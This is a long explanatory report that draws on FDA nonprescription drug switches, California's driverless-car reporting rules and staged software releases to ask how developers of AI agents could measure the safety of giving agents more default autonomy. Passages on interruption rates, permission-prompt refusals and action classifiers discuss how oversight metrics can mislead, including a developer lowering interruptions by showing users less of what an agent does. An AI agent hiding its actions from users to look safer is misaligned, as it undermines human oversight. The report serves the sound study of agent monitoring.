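The evidence about consumers' behavior had serious flaws. The company had to abandon its first actual use study because the electronic diary failed. In the second, called ACCESS, roughly a third of participants reported implausible dosing, such as taking more tablets than they had received. FDA reviewers could not find the cause and wrote that the problem called all of the study's data on actual use into question.

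Understanding of the breast cancer warning in ACCESS also fell well short of its target. More than half of the participants who had unexplained vaginal bleeding and had not discussed it with a doctor wrongly said that the pill was appropriate for them. The FDA usually wants about a third of participants in such studies to have limited literacy, but in ACCESS about 14% did.

Even so, the advisers voted 17 to 0 in May 2023 that the benefits of nonprescription sale exceeded the risks, and the FDA approved it that July. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023) records that the advisers relied mainly on broad clinical experience with the drug, along with the data presented. They thought inappropriate use was unlikely to cause harm and that lack of access was the greater problem. One adviser said that women with a history of breast cancer would almost always be under an oncologist's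 care and would know to avoid hormones.

The choice of comparator also helps explain the vote. In ACCESS, the company estimated 2.2 pregnancies per 100 women per year. FDA reviewers counted more pregnancies and estimated 3.4, or 4.4 once they excluded participants with implausible reports. The interval around the 4.4 estimate ran from 1.9 to 8.8. But with contraceptives already available without a prescription, such as condoms and spermicides, more than 10% of women become pregnant in the first year of typical use, which is above even the top of that interval. The figures are not strictly comparable, partly because some women in ACCESS may have used other contraception too, but the drug's failure rate could have been well above the estimates and still lower than that of the existing options.

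For adherence, the company instead compared consumers with prescription users. According to Duke-Margolis' *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs Transcript*, a record of a 2026 meeting held with the FDA, the company found that women with a prescription took such pills about 85% of the time. After discussions with the FDA, it set a goal that 85% of nonprescription users should do as well. The goal did not require consumers to be more reliable than patients who had seen a doctor, and Anthropic followed the same logic when it chose an average user as its comparator.

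The advisers' reasoning was weakest for women with limited literacy. They agreed that these women faced the highest risk of unintended pregnancy and would gain most from easier access to the drug, but that potential benefit does not show that they would use it correctly. According to the minutes, the advisers did not comment on how little data there was.

The advisers could forgive the flaws in Opill's ACCESS study because they had decades of experience with the drug and a good idea of the worst likely outcomes, and because the alternatives were clearly inferior. A company that changes what an agent may do a few months after releasing its underlying model has little of this, so the Opill case does not show that a developer can rely on a poor study. The FDA also describes its pass marks as targets rather than automatic stops, which leaves room for judgment. In Opill's case, outside experts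 who had read the agency's critical review made that judgment. If a developer set its own pass marks and then decided by itself to overlook a failure, the marks would offer little protection.

When the FDA asked how a future study could improve on ACCESS, the advisers suggested daily reminders, a trial run of the diary and payment that did not depend on the number of entries. Agent developers have an advantage because software can log every action without relying on anyone's memory. They would still have to ask users what they thought the agent was allowed to do, and those answers could be as unreliable as the diaries.

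The FDA noted a further problem with Opill: a woman who takes it at irregular times may not realize that it has stopped protecting her, whereas a couple who forget a condom know at once that they have taken a risk and can use emergency contraception. The same problem applies to agents. People can't correct a failure they don't notice, so a count of complaints will understate how often such failures happen.

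### Lovastatin

Lovastatin, which lowers cholesterol, went through the same kind of studies with the opposite result. Its maker, Merck, wanted to sell a low dose without a prescription to people at moderate risk of heart disease. In January 2005, FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 against the switch, and the agency refused it.

The main evidence on consumers came from an actual use study called CUSTOM, in which people read the label and decided whether to buy the drug. To choose correctly, they had to apply a complicated rule involving several risk factors. The drug was intended for people with a 5% to 20% chance of a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, over the next ten years. Many people who chose it fell outside that range, including some whose risk was too low for them to benefit much and others whose risk was high enough that they needed stronger treatment. The FDA cited these poor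 choices as one of its reasons for refusing.

Eric Brass, an emeritus professor of medicine at UCLA, revisited the case at the 2026 meeting. According to the Duke-Margolis transcript, which comes with a warning that it contains errors, Brass modeled the outcomes for a million users like the people who had chosen the drug, including those who had chosen it wrongly. The model predicted 33,000 fewer cardiovascular events. People in the low-risk group would have benefited somewhat. Those in the high-risk group would have done better with stronger treatment, but most of them were taking nothing.

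If the model is right, the FDA refused a switch that would have prevented many heart attacks because buyers did not follow the label closely enough. But the model takes the drug's effect from published research, so it holds only if people who buy lovastatin without a doctor keep taking it about as reliably as the patients in that research did. It also depends on how many high-risk buyers would otherwise have seen a doctor and received something better. Brass suggested that the program could have encouraged these buyers to see a doctor, but the model does not show that they would have done so.

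Some users of both Opill and lovastatin misjudged whether the drug suited them, and the important question was what happened to those users. The Opill advisers answered it mainly from clinical experience, while Brass calculated an answer. When a study finds that users misunderstand a default, agent developers could likewise estimate how much damage the misunderstanding would cause. They would need a good estimate of how severe each kind of error is, which nobody yet has for many agent actions.

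### Nonprescription sale with an added condition

For most of this history, the FDA had to choose between requiring a prescription and relying on the label alone. The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) created an option in between. If the label alone cannot ensure that people choose and use a drug correctly, a company may sell it without a prescription if buyers meet an extra condition. For example, they might have to answer health questions in an app or by phone, or watch a video and show that they understood it. Buyers who give the wrong answers cannot purchase the drug.

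The company must apply separately for approval of such a product and tell the FDA when the condition fails. Selling the drug without applying the condition as approved is illegal. The prescription version can stay on the market, so a person who cannot meet the condition can still get the drug through a doctor.

This arrangement resembles an action classifier. In both, an automatic check replaces a person's approval, and people can still turn to a human if the check blocks a request. But the FDA approves each added condition for a particular drug, based on evidence about the people who will use it, and learns of failures afterwards, whereas an agent developer can replace its classifier in an afternoon without telling anyone.

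The rule took effect in May 2025 and had changed little by the end of that year. FDA Law Blog's *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* (2025) observed that it had not yet increased the choice of nonprescription drugs and that few drugs had switched from prescription to nonprescription sale in recent years. At the 2026 meeting, an executive at Kenvue, which makes Tylenol, objected to the requirement that companies first show that an ordinary label does not work. The executive proposed testing the label and the added condition side by side in one trial, with rules for stopping early, to save time and measure how much the condition helps.

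### The 2026 dispute over behavior studies

By then the FDA's leadership had begun to question the studies. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Push for Nonprescription Drugs Risks Cost Shift to Consumers* (2026) reports that Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said "everything should be over-the-counter" unless a drug is addictive, unsafe or requires monitoring. According to MedBen, in April 2026 Makary criticized the requirement to prove that people can read a drug's instructions and take it correctly as "just not common sense."

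Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Seeks Relaxed FDA Oversight to Move Drugs to Over Counter* (2026) describes similar complaints that manufacturers had made to the FDA in February. Kenvue called the FDA's approach "overly paternalistic" and said that exchanges about label wording could add years to a program. Opella, the maker of Allegra, wanted more certainty about what the agency would accept. Perrigo, which owns Opill, proposed that a label comprehension study be enough to show that people can choose and use a drug safely.

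Opill's results are some of the best evidence against Perrigo's proposal. Participants in the comprehension study understood the warning not to combine Opill with other hormonal contraceptives well enough to meet the target. In ACCESS, 11 people, about 1%, combined them anyway, and three of them started the second product after joining the study. The advisers were not worried about such a small number, but it shows that people can pass a test on a warning and then ignore it, and 1% could be far too many if the combination were more dangerous.

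Behavior studies can also improve a product, a benefit companies tend to leave out when they describe the studies as a hurdle. At the 2026 meeting, the psychologist Ruth Day described an experiment with an aspirin label that put the warning about stomach bleeding at the end of the section on alcohol. When Day's laboratory gave the warning its own heading, the share of correct answers about it doubled. Without testing readers, the manufacturer would have had no reason to suspect that a warning printed on every package was so easy to miss.

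The companies have a stronger case about unpredictability. In February 2026 they were still relying on 2010 guidance for comprehension studies and 2013 guidance for self-selection studies. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that Congress has given the FDA until May 2027 to issue guidance clarifying the standards for switches.

It is uncertain how far the FDA will move before then. Makary left in May 2026 (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). On December 1, *Sara Brenner Named Acting FDA Commissioner as Diamantas Exits* (Halpern, 2026) reported another change in leadership and listed the pace of rulemaking on nonprescription drugs among the things for pharmacists to watch. The FDA has also asked for comments on how a company could switch a drug to nonprescription sale when another firm holds the original approval, according to RAPS, a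 professional society for regulatory specialists. Companies still need data to make a switch, despite Makary's presumption in favor of nonprescription sale. The acting head of the FDA's nonprescription office told the 2026 meeting that the agency cannot simply declare a drug nonprescription and tries to request only the studies a particular drug needs.

Brass offered a way to decide which studies those are. He argued that how often people make a mistake matters less than what it does to them, so the pass mark for each instruction should depend on the clinical consequences of ignoring it. Another speaker, Russell Bradford, whose company runs such studies for manufacturers, gave the example of an invented blood pressure drug. It could make blood pressure fall dangerously if taken with a certain lung medicine, so nearly everyone would have to heed the warning against combining them. The label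 would also recommend taking the drug in the morning, when it works about 5% better. Little harm would follow if half of users took it at night, so the company might not need a pass mark for that instruction.

Brass added that a switch must offer more than convenience to outweigh its clinical risks. Omeprazole, a heartburn drug, met that standard. After it became available without a prescription, patients made an estimated five million fewer doctor visits for heartburn, and emergency visits for gastrointestinal bleeding did not rise, though some had feared they would.

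The same reasoning would set different pass marks for different actions by an inbox agent. Users who do not realize that it may archive newsletters without asking lose a few seconds finding one again, so a developer could tolerate many users misunderstanding this. If they do not realize that it may empty the trash or reply to a client, they may lose something permanently, so almost all users should understand this before it becomes the default.

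## What disengagement reports and crash rates show about driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides when a car can operate without a human driver. A company must get three permits in order. The first allows it to test its cars on public roads with a safety driver, who watches the road and takes control when necessary. The second allows it to test them with nobody at the wheel. The third, a deployment permit, allows commercial use.

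A safety driver in a self-driving car has much the same job as a user who watches an agent and can stop it. For years, the best-known public measure of how well the cars drove themselves was how often the safety driver had to take over. Researchers now have a better measure, the cars' crash rate compared with that of human drivers, but it becomes informative only after the cars have driven many millions of miles.

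### What a disengagement report counted

A disengagement is a switch from self-driving to human control during testing. From 2014, companies with testing permits had to report their disengagements and mileage to the DMV every year. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing data from autonomous vehicles, quotes the legal definition, which covered failures of the technology and cases in which "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take "immediate manual control".

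The paper points out that the law did not clearly define "immediate" or "safe operation". The DMV's definition counted a takeover if safety required it, but in 2026 the department wrote that the old rule had covered any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that followed the definition closely could report far fewer disengagements than one that followed the broader description.

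Suppose two companies test identical cars with identical software for 100,000 miles each. The software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 2,000 miles downtown. Company A tests in the suburbs and does not report takeovers if a later simulation shows that the car would not have hit anything. Company B tests downtown and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy.

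| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after a dangerous mistake | 10 | 50 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 0 | 150 |
| Takeovers left out of the report | 6 | 0 |
| Disengagements reported | 4 | 200 |
| Miles per disengagement | 25,000 | 500 |

Company A appears fifty times better, although the cars are the same. Company B's test is probably safer, because its drivers step in early, and the company is learning more about difficult streets.

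Publishing the count gives companies a reason to behave like Company A. They can improve their figure by testing on easier roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes the tests more dangerous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a developer may also change the threshold at which the software hands control back by itself. The lowest rate any manufacturer reported in California for 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. That figure alone cannot show whether the cars drove unusually well or the drivers waited unusually long before taking over.

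Trends over time are just as ambiguous. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes earlier research in which car-initiated disengagements became less common while driver-initiated ones stayed frequent. The researchers took this as a sign that people still did not trust the technology. But companies may also have moved to harder routes or told drivers to be careful, and the reports contain too little information to tell these explanations apart.

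California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) states that disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports for the year to November 2025 covered more than 9 million test miles but left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states.

The disengagement reports also left out commercial service, because the DMV never required them for driving under a deployment permit. The count therefore stopped when the public began to depend on the cars. Even if the DMV had required the reports, a low count would have meant little for a car with no safety driver, because nobody on board could take over.

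### What California requires now

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that abolish disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". According to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, outside commenters had also pressed for the change, arguing that the old rule led companies to report too many routine takeovers that had nothing to do with safety.

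Companies must now report several other things. The definitions below come mainly from the version of the rules that the DMV described in February, two months before adopting them.

| Measure | What it counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the car from driving reliably | Testing with a safety driver, and deployment |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to intervene | Driverless testing and deployment |
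| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing with and without a safety driver |
| Miles driven | Distance on public roads | Testing and deployment |

Counting only system failures would remove Company B's 150 precautionary takeovers from the comparison, but the companies would still have driven different routes. Someone would also have to decide why each driver took over, and the company is usually in the best position to judge this in its own favor.

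Hard braking is less open to dispute because instruments can measure it. But a car may brake hard for a good reason, such as a child running into the road. The measure also leaves out slower streets. In the crash study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) discussed below, 48% of the driverless crashes involving Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less.

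The mileage requirement may be the most useful of these changes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash. The DMV will now have those mileage figures for driving in California.

A company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its cars are safe enough for the stated use. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reports that the safety case must address at least 14 areas and that the DMV will evaluate it. Because the evidence may be highly technical and very long, the DMV asks for a description of how it supports the argument. Before granting a deployment permit, the department must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The rules do not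 define that term, so they specify neither what the cars should be compared with nor what margin is required.

The rules link new permissions to new evidence. According to the Covington lawyers, a company must apply to modify its permit if it makes any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days the cars operate. A modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. An agent developer that followed this practice would gather new evidence before extending an agent's default permissions from editing files to sending email.

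### What 50,000 miles can rule out

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also sets out minimum testing distances. A company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy a light vehicle. For heavy vehicles, each phase is 500,000 miles.

If a car drives 50,000 miles without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once every 17,000 miles. Human drivers do far better than that. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that people driving in four urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one every 246,000 miles. At that rate, an average driver has an 82% chance of covering 50,000 miles without such a crash. A car that crashed ten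 times as often would still have a 13% chance.

The safety-driver phase provides less evidence than its mileage suggests, because the driver is there to prevent crashes. The heavy-vehicle requirement is more demanding, but 500,000 miles without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one per 167,000 miles.

The mileage requirement is more useful for failures that happen often. A car that gets stuck every 2,000 miles would get stuck about 25 times in 50,000 miles, and the company would almost certainly notice. The requirement can therefore keep an obviously unready car off the road, but almost all the assurance about serious crashes has to come from the safety case.

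Comparing death rates takes many more miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They used a death rate for human drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

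Other goals would require even more miles, in some cases hundreds of billions. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before the cars went on sale. A regulator that waited for such proof would wait indefinitely, because the cars could accumulate enough miles only by entering service. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), early release might help the cars improve sooner and save more lives overall, but crashes by immature cars could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry.

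### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough driving for researchers to count crashes instead of takeovers. They divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with a benchmark, the crash rate for human drivers in similar conditions. Waymo publishes such a comparison and explains how it builds the benchmark.

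Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers have to use crashes of similar severity. Until 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Data on human drivers come mostly from police reports, which leave out many minor crashes. Comparing all reported crashes would make robotaxis look misleadingly dangerous, so Waymo concentrates on crashes in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed.

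Towing can be a misleading sign of crash severity, even though it seems objective. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage alone does not explain this difference, because the automated cars were often standing still when another vehicle hit them. Operators tow an automated car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

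The human crash rate used for comparison should also come from similar roads. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a statistical comparison, so the result does not apply to freeway driving. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark to match how much its cars drive in each small area of a city. For example, if people had six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and did half their driving in each, their average would be four. For a robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the fair benchmark would be five.

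Finally, both rates have to count the same thing. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them. Comparing it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would wrongly make it look twice as dangerous.

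After these adjustments, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the benchmark. The rates below are per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

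The cars were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with the roughly 1,020 that the benchmark predicts. Injury crashes between vehicles fell most at intersections, by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

A large difference in crash rates can be detected without hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using only 64 Waymo crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Because the whole interval is far below 1, the result shows that the cars crashed less often, which is a stronger finding than noninferiority. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) had already noted that a study needs fewer miles when the difference is large or when it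 counts frequent, minor events.

### Objections to Waymo's result

Critics can object that Waymo chose an easy benchmark. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing at a lower rate than humans does not by itself make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a good answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it is less helpful to a careful driver who is thinking of taking one.

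In a study conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than those drivers, but Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had considerably more, so Waymo's record is poor evidence about any other company's cars.

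The choice of benchmark also affects the size of the result. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's rate includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while the lower rate is an average over the whole urban area and leaves out unreported crashes. The two studies also counted Waymo's own crashes differently. Both found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 90% fewer by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by that of Teoh and colleagues, so the direction of the result is much more certain than the exact percentage.

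Underreporting creates a similar uncertainty. US officials estimate that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises its benchmark to allow for this. Without the correction, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. Waymo notes that it doesn't make this correction for crashes where an airbag deployed, and its rate of those crashes was also 82% lower.

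Teoh and colleagues dealt with underreporting differently. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 159 as reportable or possibly reportable and considered this conservative, because the police were involved in only some of them. But the police were also involved in 16% of the crashes they left out. In total, the police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted, so the method may be less conservative than they thought. Still, even if they had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would be 37% below the human one.

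Another weakness of injury figures is that robotaxis often travel empty, so their crashes have fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Jang looked at several companies and found that someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars but only 28% of the driverless ones. For driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo again points to its airbag figures, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. This answers much of the objection, but passengers may reasonably want a separate injury rate for occupied cars, and nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate it.

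If an agent often works on disposable copies of files, its rate of harm per session will be low partly because there is little to damage, just as an empty driverless car has no passengers to injure. A fair comparison would require a separate rate for sessions in which the agent could reach something valuable.

Waymo's mileage and crash totals also combine many versions of its software. The company argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyze, and that researchers have long pooled data from different manufacturers' systems in studies of features such as automatic braking. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether each new version is ready.

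Pooling miles across software versions is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect, but it could hide a bad update. At Waymo's usual rate, a version that drives 5 million miles will be in three or four injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about seven, which could easily happen by chance. The overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. Developers often replace the models inside AI agents, so a long record of safe sessions may come mostly from software that users no longer run.

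Another objection is that Waymo is assessing itself. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from federally required reports, that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis, and that journals have peer-reviewed its methods. The IIHS study is the best independent support. Insurers fund the institute, and its researchers, using their own method, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes.

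But IIHS still had to use Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' own crash descriptions. Jang found 26 crashes in which contact-point data indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model that read only the companies' descriptions identified seven of them. Human readers might do better, but they would be working from the same text. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that the company operating a system usually has the most complete data about it and also has an interest in the result.

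The evidence about deaths is the thinnest. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. The IIHS study found no deaths in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance, so zero was quite likely even at the human rate. Waymo does report a combined count of crashes that caused serious injury or death. It recorded about three, compared with a predicted 58, although this count can miss cases in which Waymo could not obtain the police report.

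Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how its software would have driven in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have. But simulating those crashes cannot reveal a kind of fatal mistake that only software would make, and the combined figure for deaths and serious injuries would reflect such a mistake only after it had happened.

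### Counting how often users interrupt an agent

An interruption of an AI agent resembles a disengagement, and a falling interruption rate likewise doesn't prove that the agent is safe. Suppose users interrupt an inbox agent in 8% of sessions in the spring and 4% in the fall. The agent may have improved, but the rate could also have fallen because users started giving it easier tasks or stopped watching, or because the developer stopped counting cases in which a user pauses the agent to rephrase a request.

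The interruption rate can also rise for good reasons. In Anthropic's data, experienced users of Claude Code interrupted the agent more often than new users did. If they did so because they were paying closer attention at the moments that mattered, a developer who tried to lower the rate would be discouraging useful supervision. Publishing the rate would make this worse, since a developer could lower it by showing users less of what the agent is doing.

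Refusals of permission prompts have the same defect as disengagement reports under a deployment permit. Once the developer removes the prompts, users have nothing to refuse, so the count of refusals falls to zero no matter how the agent behaves. The developer therefore cannot use refusals to compare the old default with the new one.

Interruptions are still worth recording. As California now does with takeovers, a developer could separate those that followed a malfunction from those in which the user changed their mind. Reviewers who did not know which default was in force could classify each interruption from the logs. They should also examine uninterrupted sessions, because a count of interruptions misses harmful actions that the user failed to notice.

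To compare defaults, the developer would do better to follow the crash studies and count actual harms, such as lost files or messages sent to the wrong person. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses a deployed system's data to make a comparative claim first state how the claim fits the outcome, the opportunities for it to occur, the conditions of use and the comparator. For an agent, this would mean comparing similar tasks with similar access and counting harms of similar severity.

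A human benchmark will be harder to find for agents than it was for cars. Police forces had recorded human crashes for decades before robotaxis arrived, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the damage people do when they approve an agent's actions one by one. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a programmer who approved a disastrous command may feel responsible and say nothing, while one whose agent ran the same command without asking is more likely to complain. That would make the more autonomous default look worse than it is, much as strict reporting rules once did for robotaxis. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring harm the same way under both defaults, but they have to start while enough people still use the old default.

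## How software features are released in stages

Software firms often run the old and new versions of a product side by side and compare them on the same measures. In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users first and extends it to more users only if the results stay acceptable. An agent's default autonomy is a software setting, so a developer can increase it in stages too.

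### From a switched-off feature to every user

A company can ship a new feature switched off, then turn it on for chosen users with a feature flag, a switch the company controls remotely. It can also use the flag to turn the feature off again without anyone installing an update.

Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe how Microsoft then widens the audience through groups it calls rings.

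| Ring | Who gets the feature | Usual length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood | Up to several hundred developers and employee volunteers | Days to a week | The feature works, and no bug worsens a key measure by more than about 10% |
| Internal | Hundreds to thousands of employees | Up to a week | The same 10% limit, and people use the product as much as before |
| Insiders | Tens to hundreds of thousands of outside volunteers | 2 to 4 weeks | The feature improves what it was meant to improve and harms nothing else |
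| Production | Hundreds of thousands to millions of ordinary users | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | A clear benefit, sometimes weighed against losses elsewhere |

Within each ring, a random subset of users gets the feature at first, and the rest serve as a control group. If the feature passes, Microsoft turns it on for the whole ring and starts a new experiment in the next ring.

Without a control group, a company would have to compare the weeks before and after the change. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its handbook on running reliable services, warns that for a Monday release, this could compare a working day with a weekend. Xia and colleagues estimate that before-and-after comparisons reliably detect only changes of 10% or more. With a control group in the production ring, Microsoft can usually detect changes of about 0.5%.

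Google uses the term "canary" for the small group that gets a change first. In its example, a faulty release fails on 20% of requests. If the canary receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. Engineers could easily miss that in the overall figures, so they have to compare the canary with the control group. If the canary does much worse, software can automatically halt the release and restore the old version.

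The new version can also harm the control group. If an agent deletes a file from a shared folder, the loss may hurt a colleague whose own agent still asks permission. Both groups then show harm, which hides part of the difference between them. *Canary analysis* (2018) explains that Google's automated service checks only whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control group. The handbook therefore advises engineers to watch absolute measures too.

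After a full release, a company can keep a small random group, called a holdback group, on the old version for months to look for effects that take longer to appear. The drawback is that this group misses any improvements, including those in safety.

In a staged release in 2017, Microsoft's Word team tried opening documents on Android phones by default in a view designed for small screens. Most volunteers who sent comments liked it, and one main measure of success rose by about 2.5% on average. But engagement improved only among people who had edited or created a document, about 30% of users, and fell among those who only read. People also switched away from the default view within five seconds 13% more often. The team redesigned the feature so that a document opened in the new view by default only if the user had last closed it in that view.

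Giving an agent more autonomy by default could please the enthusiasts who write to the developer but serve other users badly. Reporting results separately for experienced and occasional users would reveal this, though each result would be based on less data.

### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a measure that a new feature must not worsen, whatever else it improves. It might be an app's crash rate or the number of wanted messages an inbox agent loses.

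In the early rings, Microsoft's teams move on if they see no significant worsening. They calculate beforehand how long a test must run to detect a change of a given size, which guards against passing a feature just because the test was small. Spotify instead requires evidence in favor of a change before releasing it. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the company's rule. At least one success metric must improve significantly, and every guardrail metric must pass a noninferiority test. No metric may get significantly worse, and no check on the quality of the experiment may fail.

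The ban on significant worsening would stop a classifier that met its margin but still clearly caused more harm than permission prompts.

More guardrails make a good feature harder to approve. If a feature changes nothing and each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by giving each test more power. With ten guardrails and one success metric, 80% power overall requires about 98% power for each test, which takes roughly twice as much data. The tests do not need a stricter significance level, because a harmful feature has to pass all of them.

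### Why daily checks mislead

Engineers want to stop a bad release quickly, so they look at the results every day. If they apply an ordinary test at the 5% significance level each time, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. When the two versions are equally good, ten evenly spaced looks raise the probability of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

Checking the results daily can also lead a developer to accept a default that should have failed. Suppose the developer stops a noninferiority study on the first day the result falls within the margin. With ten daily checks, the risk of accepting a default that is worse by the full margin rises from 2.5% to about 10%.

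A sequential test corrects for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each one. In a simple version, one of two equal groups uses a classifier and the other uses permission prompts. If the two are equally safe, each new harm is equally likely to occur in either group. If the classifier doubles the harm rate, each new harm has a two-thirds chance of occurring in the classifier group. The developer starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 4/3 after each harm in the classifier group and by 2/3 after each harm in the other group. Each multiplier is the probability of a harm occurring in that group if the classifier doubles the harm rate (2/3 or 1/3), divided by the probability if the two are equally safe (1/2).

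The developer stops the release if the score reaches 20. When the two arrangements are equally safe, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check after every harm without raising the risk of a false alarm above that.

Netflix uses more elaborate tests of this kind. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how these tests let the company's software monitor a canary continuously and stop it without waiting for an engineer. Schultzberg and colleagues simulate checking for deterioration ten times with sequential tests but testing for success and noninferiority only once, at the end. An agent developer could likewise stop a trial early if it finds harm but wait until the trial ends to approve more autonomy.

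### How long rare harms take to detect

If two groups each run 10,000 sessions a day, and one session in 10,000 causes serious harm, together they record about two harms a day. Under the formula for noninferiority studies, ruling out a doubling of the harm rate takes 88 harms, or about 44 days of data. Ruling out a 30% increase would take ten months. An error that occurs in 1% of sessions would produce 88 events in under 11 hours.

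A real increase in harm takes less time to detect if it is large. With the score described above, a classifier that caused ten times as much harm would trigger the alarm in a little over a day on average. One that doubled the harm would take about 18 days, by which time its users would have suffered about 36 serious harms instead of 18.

A small holdback group makes the comparison even slower. If the developer keeps only 5% of those 20,000 daily sessions on the old default, it needs about 230 days to rule out a doubling.

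A developer with a hundred times as many sessions could record 88 harms in half a day, but only if it learned of them that quickly.

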